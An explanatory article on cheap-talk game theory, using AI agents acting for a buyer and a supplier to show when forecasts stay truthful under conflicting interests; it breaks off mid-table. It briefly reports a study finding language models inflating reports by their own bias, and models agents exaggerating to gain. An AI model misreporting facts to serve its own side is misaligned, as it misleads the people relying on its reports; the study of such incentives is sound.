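# Cheap talk between AI agents: when shared information stays truthful although interests differ

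## What is cheap talk, and what counts as a truthful report?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspect that people share most private information through ordinary informal conversation, and comparatively little through prices or carefully designed contracts. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, founded the formal theory by asking how much an informed party will tell an uninformed one when the two want somewhat different things. The same question can be asked about AI agents.

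### A buyer, a supplier and a forecast

Suppose a company buys a component from a supplier, and an AI agent acts for each side. The buyer's agent has studied the sales data and expects demand of 40 units next season. The supplier's agent must decide how much capacity to build, but it knows only that the buyer's forecast is between 0 and 100 units, with every value equally likely. Before the supplier's agent decides, the buyer's agent sends it a number. The buyer would lose sales in a shortage, so its agent wants capacity to exceed expected demand by 10 units. The supplier's agent wants capacity to match expected demand, because idle capacity costs the supplier money.

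The buyer's agent is the sender, which holds private information and reports on it. The supplier's agent is the receiver, which reads the report and acts. The state is the fact that only the sender observes, here the forecast of 40. The message is the number sent, and the action is the capacity built. The bias is how far the action that is best for the sender's payoff lies above the action that is best for the receiver's payoff in the same state, here 10 units. Both agents know the bias, and the state is the only secret.

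Theorists usually rescale the state to a number ω between 0 and 1, so the forecast becomes ω = 0.4 and the bias becomes b = 0.1. If a is the action, the standard payoffs are −(a − ω)² for the receiver and −(a − ω − b)² for the sender. Each agent loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it prefers, so a miss of 20 units lowers its payoff four times as much as a miss of 10.

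The sender's strategy assigns a message to every state, and the receiver's strategy assigns an action to every message. The pair is an equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) states this as three conditions. In every state, the sender chooses a message that serves it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver chooses the best action given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule for every message the strategy produces. The condition on beliefs is strong because it means that a receiver in equilibrium knows the sender's strategy, including any habit of exaggerating.

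### Full revelation and babbling

Under full revelation, the receiver can work out the exact state from the message. This can be an equilibrium only if the sender never prefers the action that the receiver would take in some other state. The buyer's agent doesn't meet this condition, because if the supplier's agent believed every number, a buyer's agent with a forecast of 40 would say 50 and get exactly the capacity it wants.

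The failure depends on the sender being able to tell small lies. Suppose that forecasts came only in steps of 25 units, and that the supplier's agent could not interpret a message as any value in between. A sender with a forecast of 50 wants capacity of 60. Reporting 50 leaves it 10 units short, while the smallest exaggeration, 75, gives it 15 too many, so it tells the truth despite its bias. Once the steps are smaller than 20 units, exaggerating by one step brings capacity closer to what the sender wants, and full revelation fails. The same arithmetic underlies Crawford and Sobel's result that, when the bias is moderate, informative messages can reveal only which coarse interval contains the state.

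Babbling is the opposite extreme, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. It exists in every cheap-talk game, whatever the players' preferences. Suppose the supplier's agent builds 50 units, the average of all possible forecasts, no matter what it hears. No message can change that decision, so the buyer's agent loses nothing by sending a random number. Since the supplier's agent can learn nothing from random numbers, 50 is its best choice, and neither agent can gain by changing its behavior alone.

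This holds even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a worker knows her own ability, a firm has to choose her job, and both prefer the job that fits. She can tell the firm her ability, and the firm can believe her. She could equally well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm understood the code. But it is also an equilibrium for the firm to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd for people who share a language, because real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That judgement is based on how people use language and doesn't follow from the equilibrium conditions alone.

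Both agents do worse under babbling than under full revelation. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a supplier's agent that always builds 50 has an average squared error of about 833, compared with zero under full revelation. The buyer's agent loses about 933 on average under babbling and only 100, the square of its bias, under full revelation. So before seeing the forecast, the buyer's agent would also choose full revelation. It is tempted to exaggerate only once it has a particular forecast and a slightly higher number looks better. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) analyses a fuller version of the supply case, in which this temptation makes babbling the only equilibrium.

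### Truthful, informative, believed

People who ask whether AI agents are honest with one another may be asking whether the agents' reports are true, whether they carry information, or whether anyone believes them. A report can easily have one of these properties without the others. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) draws most of the distinctions needed to separate them.

A message is truthful if its literal content matches what the sender knows. In Sobel's definition, whether a statement is a lie depends only on the accepted meaning of the words and on the state, not on the listener's reaction or the speaker's motive. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. Intention had some influence on whether people called a statement a lie, but the speaker's belief that it was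 false mattered most. Because truthfulness depends on what the sender knows, an agent that accurately passes on a bad forecast is truthful. A truthful message can also leave out information, as when an agent with a forecast of 40 says "above 30".

Whether a message is informative depends on the sender's whole rule for choosing messages. A message is informative if it changes what a receiver who knows that rule should believe. If a buyer's agent says "80" every season, its report is truthful whenever the forecast is 80, but a receiver who knows the agent always says "80" learns nothing from it.

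What a message leads a receiver to believe depends on the receiver. A face-value receiver, which Sobel calls "credulous", takes the stated number as the state. A calibrated receiver has learned how the sender's messages relate to the state and uses that to correct the stated number.

If the sender always adds 10 to the forecast, every report is false but still fully informative, because a calibrated receiver subtracts 10 and recovers the forecast exactly. A face-value receiver builds 10 units too many each time. The table applies this rule and four others to a forecast of 40.

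| Sender's rule | Message | True? | Information | Calibrated receiver builds | Face-value receiver builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the forecast | "40" | Yes | Full | 40 | 40 |
| Add 10 | "50" | No | Full | 40 | 50 |
| Subtract the forecast from 100 | "60" | No | Full | 40 | 60 |
| Say only whether it is above 30 | "above 30" | Yes | Partial | 65 | 65 |
| Always say 80 | "80" | No | None | 50 | 80 |

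*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found language models adding a constant in almost exactly this way, announcing the state plus their own bias. This rule is not an equilibrium, however, because the sender can have a motive to change it even when the receiver can work out the true number. Once the supplier's agent subtracts 10, a buyer's agent that wants 50 units built has reason to say 60, and if the supplier's agent then learns to subtract 20, the buyer's agent has reason to say 70. Farrell and Rabin point out that whatever fixed discount the receiver applies, the sender can add it back on top of its bias.

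The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* quotes an executive who asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Sobel would answer that it is, because the words keep their accepted meaning, but that it need not deceive. He calls a message deceptive, roughly, if some other message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Sellers' inflated claims about their products are lies without deception when buyers fully anticipate and discount them. The post's example is a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. After the prey has adapted, the signal no longer misleads it, but if mates and predators both send it, it no longer helps the prey tell them apart either. This differs from adding 10 to every forecast, which keeps the forecasts distinguishable from one another, because perfect mimicry produces the same message in two different states.

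True messages can also do harm. Suppose the buyer's agent can say only whether the forecast is above or below 30, and the forecast is 32. The true message, "above 30", leads the supplier's agent to build 65, which is 33 too many. The false message, "below 30", would have led it to build 15, which is only 17 too few. Sobel calls a message damaging when another message would have produced a better decision for the receiver, and he shows that damaging messages occur in the informative equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's game. The receiver should still listen, because knowing which side of 30 the forecast falls on cuts its average squared error from about 833 to about 308.

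Equilibrium theory describes how much information gets through, but it does not settle whether the messages are literally true. If the sender swaps its messages around and the receiver changes its interpretations to match, neither agent's payoff changes. Sobel uses this to show that true but incomplete messages can produce every equilibrium outcome of Crawford and Sobel's game, and that a rule that involves lying can also produce every informative one. He also describes work with Navin Kartik on a version where higher states must go with higher messages. After dominated strategies are removed, senders in that version use only the highest messages, so they all exaggerate without fooling anyone.

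### Evidence, deposits and promises

The predictions above depend on all the defining features of cheap talk. In costly signalling, messages are not free. For example, the buyer's agent might pay a non-refundable deposit on 60 units. This makes little sense if its forecast is 20, so the payment conveys information that the number alone could not. In disclosure, the sender provides evidence that the receiver can check, such as signed customer orders, instead of making claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes disclosure models as ones in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie.

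In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a reporting rule before it sees the state, and the receiver can rely on that rule. Wolitzky notes that this commitment lets the two reach more outcomes, because the sender no longer needs an incentive to follow the rule after seeing the state. With the payoffs used here, the buyer's agent would commit to reporting its forecast exactly and would lose only the 100 due to its bias.

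Talk about facts also differs from talk about plans. The forecast exists before anyone speaks, so a message cannot change it. "We will order 50 units" describes a future action, and whether the listener believes it may change what the speaker prefers to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a statement. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If two friends care only about eating together somewhere good, and one says which restaurant she will go to, her statement passes both tests.

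A message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. In a game that Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also benefits if her partner hunts stag, getting 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that such talk achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would help a good deal.

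The buyer's promise to order 50 units fails both tests. A buyer that expects to sell only 40 would still want the supplier to believe the promise, and would have no reason to order the extra 10 once the capacity was in place. Unless a contract backs the promise, the supplier's agent still has to work out what the buyer really expects to sell.

For private facts such as forecasts and stock levels, Crawford and Sobel predict that the receiver does better as the agents' preferences draw closer, provided the agents settle on the most informative equilibrium available. Their argument assumes that the sender exaggerates whenever it benefits from doing so, and that the receiver knows this. AI agents may have learned other habits in training, as senders or as receivers. To test whether the closeness of their preferences determines how much they truthfully share, a study has to measure how much a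 calibrated receiver could learn from their reports and, separately, whether the reports are true.

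## Why do differing preferences reduce a report to intervals?

Reports are reduced to the coarse intervals that Crawford and Sobel found because a biased sender would misreport the state if the receiver believed anything more exact. If the bias is large enough, only one interval remains, and the receiver learns nothing from the report. When all states are equally likely and both agents have squared losses, a few lines of algebra give the exact intervals and the bias at which only one remains.

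### What the model assumes

Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers many kinds of payoff. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates its conditions. The state can be any number from 0 to 1. In each state, each agent has a single best action, and its payoff falls as the action taken moves away from that point in either direction. A higher state raises both agents' best actions, and the sender's is higher than the receiver's in every state.

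Because a single action is best for the sender, the sender can get too much as well as too little. A buyer's agent that wants 50 units of capacity would rather have 45 than 90. If it always wanted as much as possible, it would send whichever message produced the most capacity, regardless of its forecast, and the supplier's agent would learn nothing.

The condition on higher states makes informative messages possible. Under this condition, each agent gains more from a given increase in the action when the state is higher. A buyer's agent with a high forecast therefore has more reason to ask for a lot of capacity than one with a low forecast, so the two may willingly send different messages.

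Squared losses meet all these conditions: the receiver's best action is ω and the sender's is ω + b. Many applications combine squared losses with equally likely states, which economists call the uniform-quadratic case.

### Why exact reports fail

If the receiver can work out the exact state from the message, a sender in state ω can get its favorite action, ω + b, by sending the message for state ω + b, just as the buyer's agent would say 50 instead of 40. The sender loses b² if it tells the truth and nothing if it lies this way. If ω + b is above 1, it sends the message for state 1, which still beats the truth unless ω is already 1. With a bias of 0.001 the gain from lying is only a millionth, but any gain is enough because the model has no penalty for lying. Such a penalty could outweigh a gain that small. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) states that full revelation is an equilibrium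 in a single round of the uniform-quadratic game if and only if b = 0.

Slightly blurred reports fail for a similar reason. Suppose the buyer's agent has a bias of 10 units, meaning it wants the supplier's agent to build 10 more than its forecast. If one message would lead the supplier's agent to build 40 units and another to build 50, the buyer's agent is indifferent between them when its forecast is 35 and prefers the first when its forecast is lower. A supplier's agent that understands this knows that the first message can come only from forecasts below 35, so it would never build as many as 40 units in response.

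Wolitzky uses this reasoning to prove that every equilibrium divides the states into intervals. For any two actions that occur in an equilibrium, there is a state in which the sender is indifferent between them. The sender prefers the lower action in lower states and the higher action in higher states. The states that lead to the two actions therefore lie on opposite sides of that state, so the states that lead to each action form an unbroken interval.

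The same argument limits the number of intervals. The receiver takes the lower of two actions only in states up to the one where the sender is indifferent between them, so the lower action can't be above that state. With squared losses, the sender's favorite action in that state is halfway between the two actions and b above the state. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart. In the example of the buyer's agent, any two capacities that the supplier's agent builds in equilibrium must be at least 20 units apart, so only a few can fit between 0 and 100.

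### Finding the boundaries

In the uniform-quadratic case, a receiver that learns only that the state is between p and q minimizes its expected squared error by choosing the midpoint, (p + q)/2. If it learns only that the state is in the next interval, from q to r, it chooses (q + r)/2.

A sender exactly at the boundary q must be indifferent between these two actions. If it strictly preferred the higher one, so would senders slightly below q, and they would switch messages. With squared losses, indifference means that the sender's favorite action, q + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

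q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

r − q = (q − p) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

If two neighboring intervals were equally long, the boundary between them would be halfway between the two actions. A sender at the boundary wants an action b above it, so it would choose the higher one. For the sender to be indifferent, the two actions must be equally far from the one it wants, so their average must be b above the boundary. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint by half the added length and the average of the two actions by a quarter of it, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one.

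The lengths must add up to 1. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the total is Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), so

ℓ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1)

This length is positive only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals therefore require a bias below 1/4, three require a bias below 1/12, four below 1/24 and five below 1/40. At b = 1/4 the lower of two intervals has zero length, and at this bias or any larger one, babbling is the only equilibrium. The most informative equilibrium has N intervals when b is at least 1/(2N(N + 1)) and below 1/(2N(N − 1)), as Tang and Ogaku (2025) state in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*.

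To establish an equilibrium, it is enough to check that the sender is indifferent between the two neighboring messages at each boundary. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) includes a short proof for a related model. Because the receiver's actions rise from each interval to the next and the sender's losses are quadratic, indifference at the boundaries means the sender has no reason to send any other interval's message.

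A bias of 0.04 lies between 1/40 and 1/24, so at most four intervals are possible. The lowest has length 1/4 − 0.24 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. At the boundary of 0.51, the sender wants 0.55, which is 0.205 away from both 0.345 and 0.755. This equilibrium has four messages, but the lowest covers only 1% of the states and the highest covers almost half.

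With a bias of 0.12, only two intervals are possible. Their lengths are 0.26 and 0.74, and the receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. A sender in state 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from either action.

The buyer's agent has a bias of 0.1, which puts the boundary at 0.3. It can credibly say whether its forecast is above or below 30 units, and the supplier's agent then builds 65 units if the report is "above" and 15 if it is "below". The buyer's agent is usually tempted to exaggerate demand, so low reports are easier to believe and therefore more precise than high ones.

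The supplier's agent can't get around this limit by asking a follow-up question. Suppose that after hearing "above 30" it asked whether the forecast was above 45, and built 37.5 units if the answer was no. A buyer's agent with a forecast of 29, which wants 39 units, would now say "above 30" and then "no", because an honest "below 30" would get it only 15. Two answers from the same sender amount to one longer message, so the same boundary conditions apply.

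With other payoffs or other distributions of states, the intervals needn't grow by a constant amount. Crawford and Sobel's theorem still guarantees that there is a largest number of intervals, and at least one equilibrium for that number and for every smaller one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem stands. In the uniform-quadratic case, the result also follows from the formula for ℓ, because a bias small enough for N intervals is small enough for any lower number.

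### What the missing detail costs

If the receiver knows only that the state is in an interval of a certain length, its average squared error is that length squared, divided by 12. The state falls in the interval with a probability equal to the length. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues show in setting up their benchmark for language models. Substituting the lengths found above gives

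expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the receiver would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. With b = 0.04, the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so more than half of the loss comes from the unequal lengths. Under babbling, N is 1, the second term is zero, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

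| Bias b | Intervals | Lengths | Receiver's expected loss | Share of babbling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, rising in steps of 0.04 to 0.263 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 42% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.0784 | 94% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |

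The loss changes continuously with the bias, even though the number of intervals jumps. When the bias falls past a threshold, the new interval starts at zero length, so at first it makes no difference. At b = 1/12, for example, the formula gives a loss of 0.0278 for both two and three intervals. The loss doesn't jump at b = 1/4 either, because communication is already almost worthless just below that threshold. At b = 0.24 the sender can still report two intervals, but the lower one covers only 2% of the states.

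For small biases, the receiver's loss is close to b/3, much more than it would lose if it could commit to taking whatever action the sender named. The sender would then name ω + b, and the receiver would lose only b². With a bias of 0.04, that is 0.0016, about an eighth of the loss from cheap talk. For every bias below 1/4, the receiver would do better by handing over the decision than by listening and then choosing for itself. Wolitzky calls this arrangement delegation and distinguishes it from cheap talk, in which the receiver can't make such a commitment.

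### Which equilibrium will the agents play?

When the bias allows four intervals, there are also equilibria with three, two and one. Before the state is known, both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The receiver's errors average out to zero within each interval, so the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². Greater average accuracy therefore helps both agents equally. By the loss formula, going from N − 1 intervals to N lowers the expected loss whenever b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), which is exactly the condition for the N-interval equilibrium to exist.

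In the supply example, moving from babbling to two intervals lowers each agent's expected squared loss by about 525. Crawford and Sobel proved the same ranking for a wider class of games under a regularity condition, which requires that a longer first interval push every later boundary up too. The uniform-quadratic case satisfies this condition.

Once the buyer's agent has seen its forecast, however, it may prefer babbling. With a forecast of 40 it wants 50 units, which is what the supplier's agent builds under babbling. In the two-interval equilibrium it has to say "above 30" and gets 65. Any buyer's agent with a forecast between 22.5 and 47.5 would rather be ignored by the supplier's agent. Chen and colleagues point out that whenever there are several equilibria, some sender gets its favorite action under babbling, so they don't find the agents' shared preference before the forecast a compelling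 reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

It's also hard to rule out the less informative equilibria by asking how the receiver would interpret an unexpected message. Game theorists often eliminate equilibria this way when signals are costly. But with cheap talk, senders can use every available message in any equilibrium, for instance by choosing at random among several with the same meaning, so no message is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test, which assumes there are always unused messages and the receiver must sometimes take them literally. This test is too strong for the uniform-quadratic case, where Chen and colleagues note that none of the equilibria passes it whenever there is more than one.

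"Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria" proposes a condition called "no incentive to separate" (NITS). An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as it would by proving its state to the receiver, supposing it could. Under babbling, a buyer's agent with a forecast of 0 gets 50 units when it wants 10. It would rather prove its forecast and get nothing, since being 10 units short is better than having 40 too many, so babbling fails. In the two-interval equilibrium, the same agent gets 15 units, only 5 too many, and has no reason to prove its forecast.

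In the uniform-quadratic case, an equilibrium passes when its lowest interval is no longer than 4b. This is true exactly when no equilibrium with one more interval exists, so only the most informative equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every game that meets the regularity condition, and they show that at least one equilibrium passes even without it.

The lowest sender's wishes count for so much because senders are usually tempted to exaggerate, so a claim to have the lowest possible forecast goes against the temptation and seems believable. Others may want to make the same claim, but Chen and colleagues show that it can still be believable. If an equilibrium fails their test, there is a low range of states where senders, and only those senders, would gain if the receiver believed "my state is in this range". Under babbling with a bias of 10 units, the range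 is 0 to 20. If the supplier's agent believed the forecast was below 20, it would build 10 units. A buyer's agent with a forecast of 20 wants 30, so it is indifferent between 10 and the 50 it gets under babbling. Any agent with a lower forecast prefers 10, and any agent with a higher one prefers 50.

Chen and colleagues also derive the test from small changes to the game. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a separate small chance that the receiver takes every message at face value. As both chances shrink to zero, equilibria in which senders in higher states never send lower messages can approach only outcomes that pass the test. A small loss of utility from lying has the same effect as it shrinks to zero, if the receiver's action also never falls as the message rises. Some restriction of this kind is essential, because in a version with finitely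 many states, messages and actions, Chen and colleagues find that without it every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can survive the first change.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, build the ordering of messages into the game. Senders in higher states can't send lower messages than senders in lower states, and receivers can't respond to higher messages with lower actions. Even unused messages must have a place in this order, so under babbling the receiver would take an unused low message to come from the lowest state. Under the regularity condition, and with enough messages, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves only the outcome with the most intervals. The agents also reach this outcome from any starting point by repeatedly choosing best responses to each other's latest strategies.

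A simple version of this process has just two messages, "low" and "high". Suppose the supplier's agent first takes them to mean below and above 50 units, so it builds 25 or 75. The buyer's agent, with its bias of 10, then says "low" only if its forecast is below 40. The supplier's agent learns this and builds 20 or 70 instead. As the agents keep adjusting to each other, the boundary moves to 35, then to 32.5, and gradually approaches the equilibrium at 30. With a bias of 30 units, the boundary moves from 50 to 20, then to 5 and then to 0. The buyer's agent then says "high" whatever its forecast, so the message carries no information.

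These arguments make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable benchmark for agents that share an ordered language, such as numbers. They give less reason to expect it from agents that start with meaningless symbols and have to work out a code together. Chen and colleagues also warn that the label "most informative" needs some care, because extra intervals don't usually subdivide the old ones. With b = 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium has its boundary at 0.4, while the three-interval one has boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. A receiver that moves from two intervals to three can no longer tell a state of 0.38 from one of 0.42.

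### Facts that come in steps

Exact reports are still possible with some bias if the state can only take separate values, as in the example of forecasts in steps of 25 units. If the sender tells the truth, the receiver's action falls short of the sender's favorite by b. If neighboring states are a distance d apart, the smallest exaggeration overshoots that favorite by d − b, which is no better for the sender when b is at most d/2. Larger exaggerations overshoot by more. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium for any bias up to half the distance between states, however likely each state is.

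Chen and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, in which full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias below 1/4. Wolitzky's example has four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. That bias is small enough for full revelation in the three-state example, but it is more than half the distance between states in Wolitzky's. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 3/16. Telling the truth leads to an action of 0, which is 3/16 too low, while claiming to be in state 1/4 leads to an action only 1/16 too high, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

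The sender can still convey some information in the four-state example, but which divisions of the states work depends on how likely each state is. Suppose the sender reports only whether the state is in the lower or the upper pair. In state 1/4, it wants an action of 7/16. If all states are equally likely, the receiver chooses 1/8 or 5/8, and the sender in state 1/4 prefers 5/8, so this division fails. It works if state 1/4 is much more likely than 0 and 3/4 is much more likely than 1/2, because the two actions are then close to 1/4 and 3/4. With equally likely states, the sender can separate state 0 from the other three. The receiver then chooses 0 or 1/2, and the sender doesn't gain by misreporting in any state.

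Requiring the buyer's agent to report in multiples of 25 doesn't make it honest if its forecast can be any number. Suppose the supplier's agent takes each report as the forecast rounded to the nearest multiple. If the forecast is 36, an honest buyer's agent would report 25 and get 25 units, but it wants 46, so it reports 50. If customers order only in lots of 25, so that the forecast is always a multiple of 25, the buyer's agent has no reason to misstate it unless its bias exceeds 12.5 units.

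Even then, full revelation is only one possible equilibrium, and the test Chen and colleagues propose doesn't always rule out all the others. In their three-state example, babbling fails the test, but full revelation passes, and so does an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0.

### How close is close enough?

In Crawford and Sobel's theory, two agents' preferences are close if their best actions in the same state are close. The difference between these actions is called the bias. An agent can report a continuous fact exactly only if the bias is zero, and a fact that comes in steps only if the bias is at most half a step. In the uniform-quadratic case, a report of a continuous fact can carry some information only if the bias is less than a quarter of the range of possible states.

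What the receiver already knows determines how large a disagreement is relative to the range of possible forecasts. A bias of 10 units is a tenth of the range when the forecast could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the supplier's agent already knows from market data that the forecast is between 30 and 70, with all values in between equally likely, the same bias is a quarter of the range, and the buyer's agent can convey nothing. The supplier's agent is still better off with the market data, since its expected squared error is about 133, compared with 308 when it relied on the report alone.

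The size of the stakes doesn't by itself change the intervals. If every loss of the buyer's agent were a thousand times larger, the agent would still have the same favorite actions and the same points of indifference. A dispute over price doesn't change the intervals either, as long as the report affects only capacity. With a bias of 30 units, the report carries no information, even though both agents want more capacity when demand is higher.

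The exact threshold of a quarter depends on the assumptions that all states are equally likely and losses are squared. The division into finitely many intervals holds more generally, but it requires the sender's bias to be in the same direction in every state. According to Gordon and colleagues, if the sender wants more than the receiver in some states and less in others, equilibria with any number of intervals sometimes exist.

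The theory also assumes that there is only one thing to report. Wolitzky describes a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller knows the quality of two products and wants to sell either one. With only one product, the seller would always praise it and the buyer would learn nothing. With two, the seller can truthfully say which is better, since it doesn't care which one the buyer takes. If the two qualities and the value of the buyer's outside option are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller's report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the buyer better off too.

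## How large is the conflict of interest when a buyer shares a demand forecast?

Under a simple wholesale contract, the conflict is so severe that a buyer's forecast can't influence its supplier, even if the two firms want almost the same capacity. The buyer pays nothing for capacity it doesn't use, so it never loses when the supplier builds too much. If the buyer bears enough of the cost of unused capacity, its forecasts can be informative, and the terms of the contract determine how far the two firms' interests differ.

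### What the supplier builds

In the model of *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, a manufacturer (the buyer) needs a component from a supplier. Demand for the buyer's product is

D = μ + ξ + ε

where μ is an average that both firms know, ξ is the buyer's private forecast of how far demand will depart from that average, and ε is noise that neither firm can foresee. The buyer sends a report about ξ, and the supplier then pays for capacity K. Once demand is clear, the buyer orders what it can sell and the supplier delivers as much as its capacity allows. The buyer pays a wholesale price for each unit delivered.

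Let M be the supplier's margin on a delivered unit, before the cost of capacity, and let c be the cost of a unit of capacity. The supplier's expected profit is M × E[min(D, K)] − cK. Another unit of capacity costs c for certain but earns M only if demand exceeds K. The supplier should therefore add capacity until

P(D > K) = c/M

If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, a supplier that knows ξ builds

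K* = μ + ξ + F⁻¹(1 − c/M)

The last term is a safety margin, which grows as capacity gets cheaper relative to the supplier's margin.

In a constructed example, μ is 250, the forecast is equally likely to be anything from −150 to 150, and the noise is equally likely to be anything from −75 to 75. Expected demand, μ + ξ, therefore ranges from 100 to 400 units. Each firm earns 10 per unit delivered, and capacity costs the supplier 4 per unit. The supplier accepts a 40% chance of running short, so it builds 15 units more than expected demand.

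If the supplier learns nothing about the forecast, it builds 280 units and earns an average profit of about 1,109, compared with 1,320 if it knows the forecast exactly. The buyer's average profit is about 2,229 in the first case and 2,380 in the second. So before seeing the forecast, both firms would prefer exact reports.

### Why the report has no effect

Suppose the supplier believes whatever the buyer reports, and the buyer's expected demand is 200. An honest report leads to a capacity of 215 and average sales of 188. A claim of 400 leads to a capacity of 415 and average sales of 200, because the supplier can then meet any demand. The exaggeration raises the buyer's expected profit by 120 but cuts the supplier's from 1,020 to 340, because the supplier pays for 200 extra units of capacity and sells an average of only 12 more units.

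A supplier that knows about this temptation can't solve the problem by discounting the report. Suppose two messages led to different capacities in equilibrium. Any buyer whose demand might exceed the lower capacity would strictly prefer the higher one, so only buyers whose demand is certain not to exceed the lower capacity would send the message that leads to it. A supplier that understood this would build less, because the last unit would have no chance of being sold. The lower capacity therefore can't be the supplier's best response, and every message sent in equilibrium must lead to the same capacity. Özer, Zheng and Chen conclude that standard theory predicts only an uninformative equilibrium, although participants in their laboratory experiments did cooperate.

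The distance between the firms' preferred capacities doesn't explain this result. In the constructed example, the smallest capacity that fully satisfies the buyer is 75 units above expected demand and 60 units above what the supplier would build. That 60-unit gap is a fifth of the range of forecasts, a bias of 0.2. With squared losses, the buyer could still report one of two intervals. If the noise ranged over 15 units instead of 150, the gap would be 6 units, a bias of 0.02, and squared losses would allow five intervals. Under the actual contract, the buyer's report has no influence in either case.

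The contract violates Crawford and Sobel's assumption that a single action is best for the sender in each state. Once capacity covers the highest possible demand, the buyer is indifferent to any further increase. Even when the firms' preferred capacities are close, the report is therefore informative only if the buyer loses when the supplier builds too much capacity.

### Making the buyer pay for overshooting

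Now suppose the buyer in the constructed example pays 40% of the capacity cost, whether or not it uses the capacity. Each unit costs the supplier 2.4 and the buyer 1.6. The supplier prefers to build 39 units more than expected demand, which leaves a 24% chance of running short. The buyer prefers 51 units more than expected demand, which leaves a 16% chance. Their preferred capacities differ by 12 units in every state, so the bias is 12/300, or 0.04.

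As long as capacity lies within the range of possible demand, each firm's expected profit falls with the square of the distance from its preferred capacity. The buyer loses x²/30 when capacity is x units from the level it prefers. If profits fell this way at every capacity, a bias of 0.04 would allow four intervals, with lengths of 3, 51, 99 and 147 units of expected demand.

But the longest interval takes capacity outside that range. The supplier would respond to the top message by building about 366 units, but a buyer at the bottom of that interval, with an expected demand of 253, can't sell more than 328, so about 38 units would certainly stand idle. Each idle unit costs the buyer 1.6, which is less than under the squared-loss formula. Overshooting therefore deters exaggeration less than it would under the formula, and with the exact profits only three intervals are possible, with lengths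 of about 42, 92 and 166.

In this equilibrium the supplier builds about 160, 228 or 366 units. A buyer at the first boundary, with an expected demand of 142, wants 193 units, so 160 would be 33 too few and 228 almost 35 too many. These two errors cost the buyer the same amount.

More generally, let m be the buyer's margin and s its share of the capacity cost. If the noise is uniform and the firms' preferred capacities lie within the range of possible demand, the bias is

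b = (range of noise / range of forecasts) × c × [(1 − s)/M − s/m]

The bias is zero when the firms divide the capacity cost in proportion to their margins. Here the margins are equal, so the firms want the same capacity only when each pays half the cost. If the buyer paid more than half, it would want less capacity than the supplier and would be tempted to understate demand. The table shows what happens as the buyer's share rises to 50%.

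| Buyer's share of capacity cost | Supplier's preferred capacity above expected demand | Buyer's preferred capacity above expected demand | Bias b | Intervals with squared losses | Intervals with exact profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
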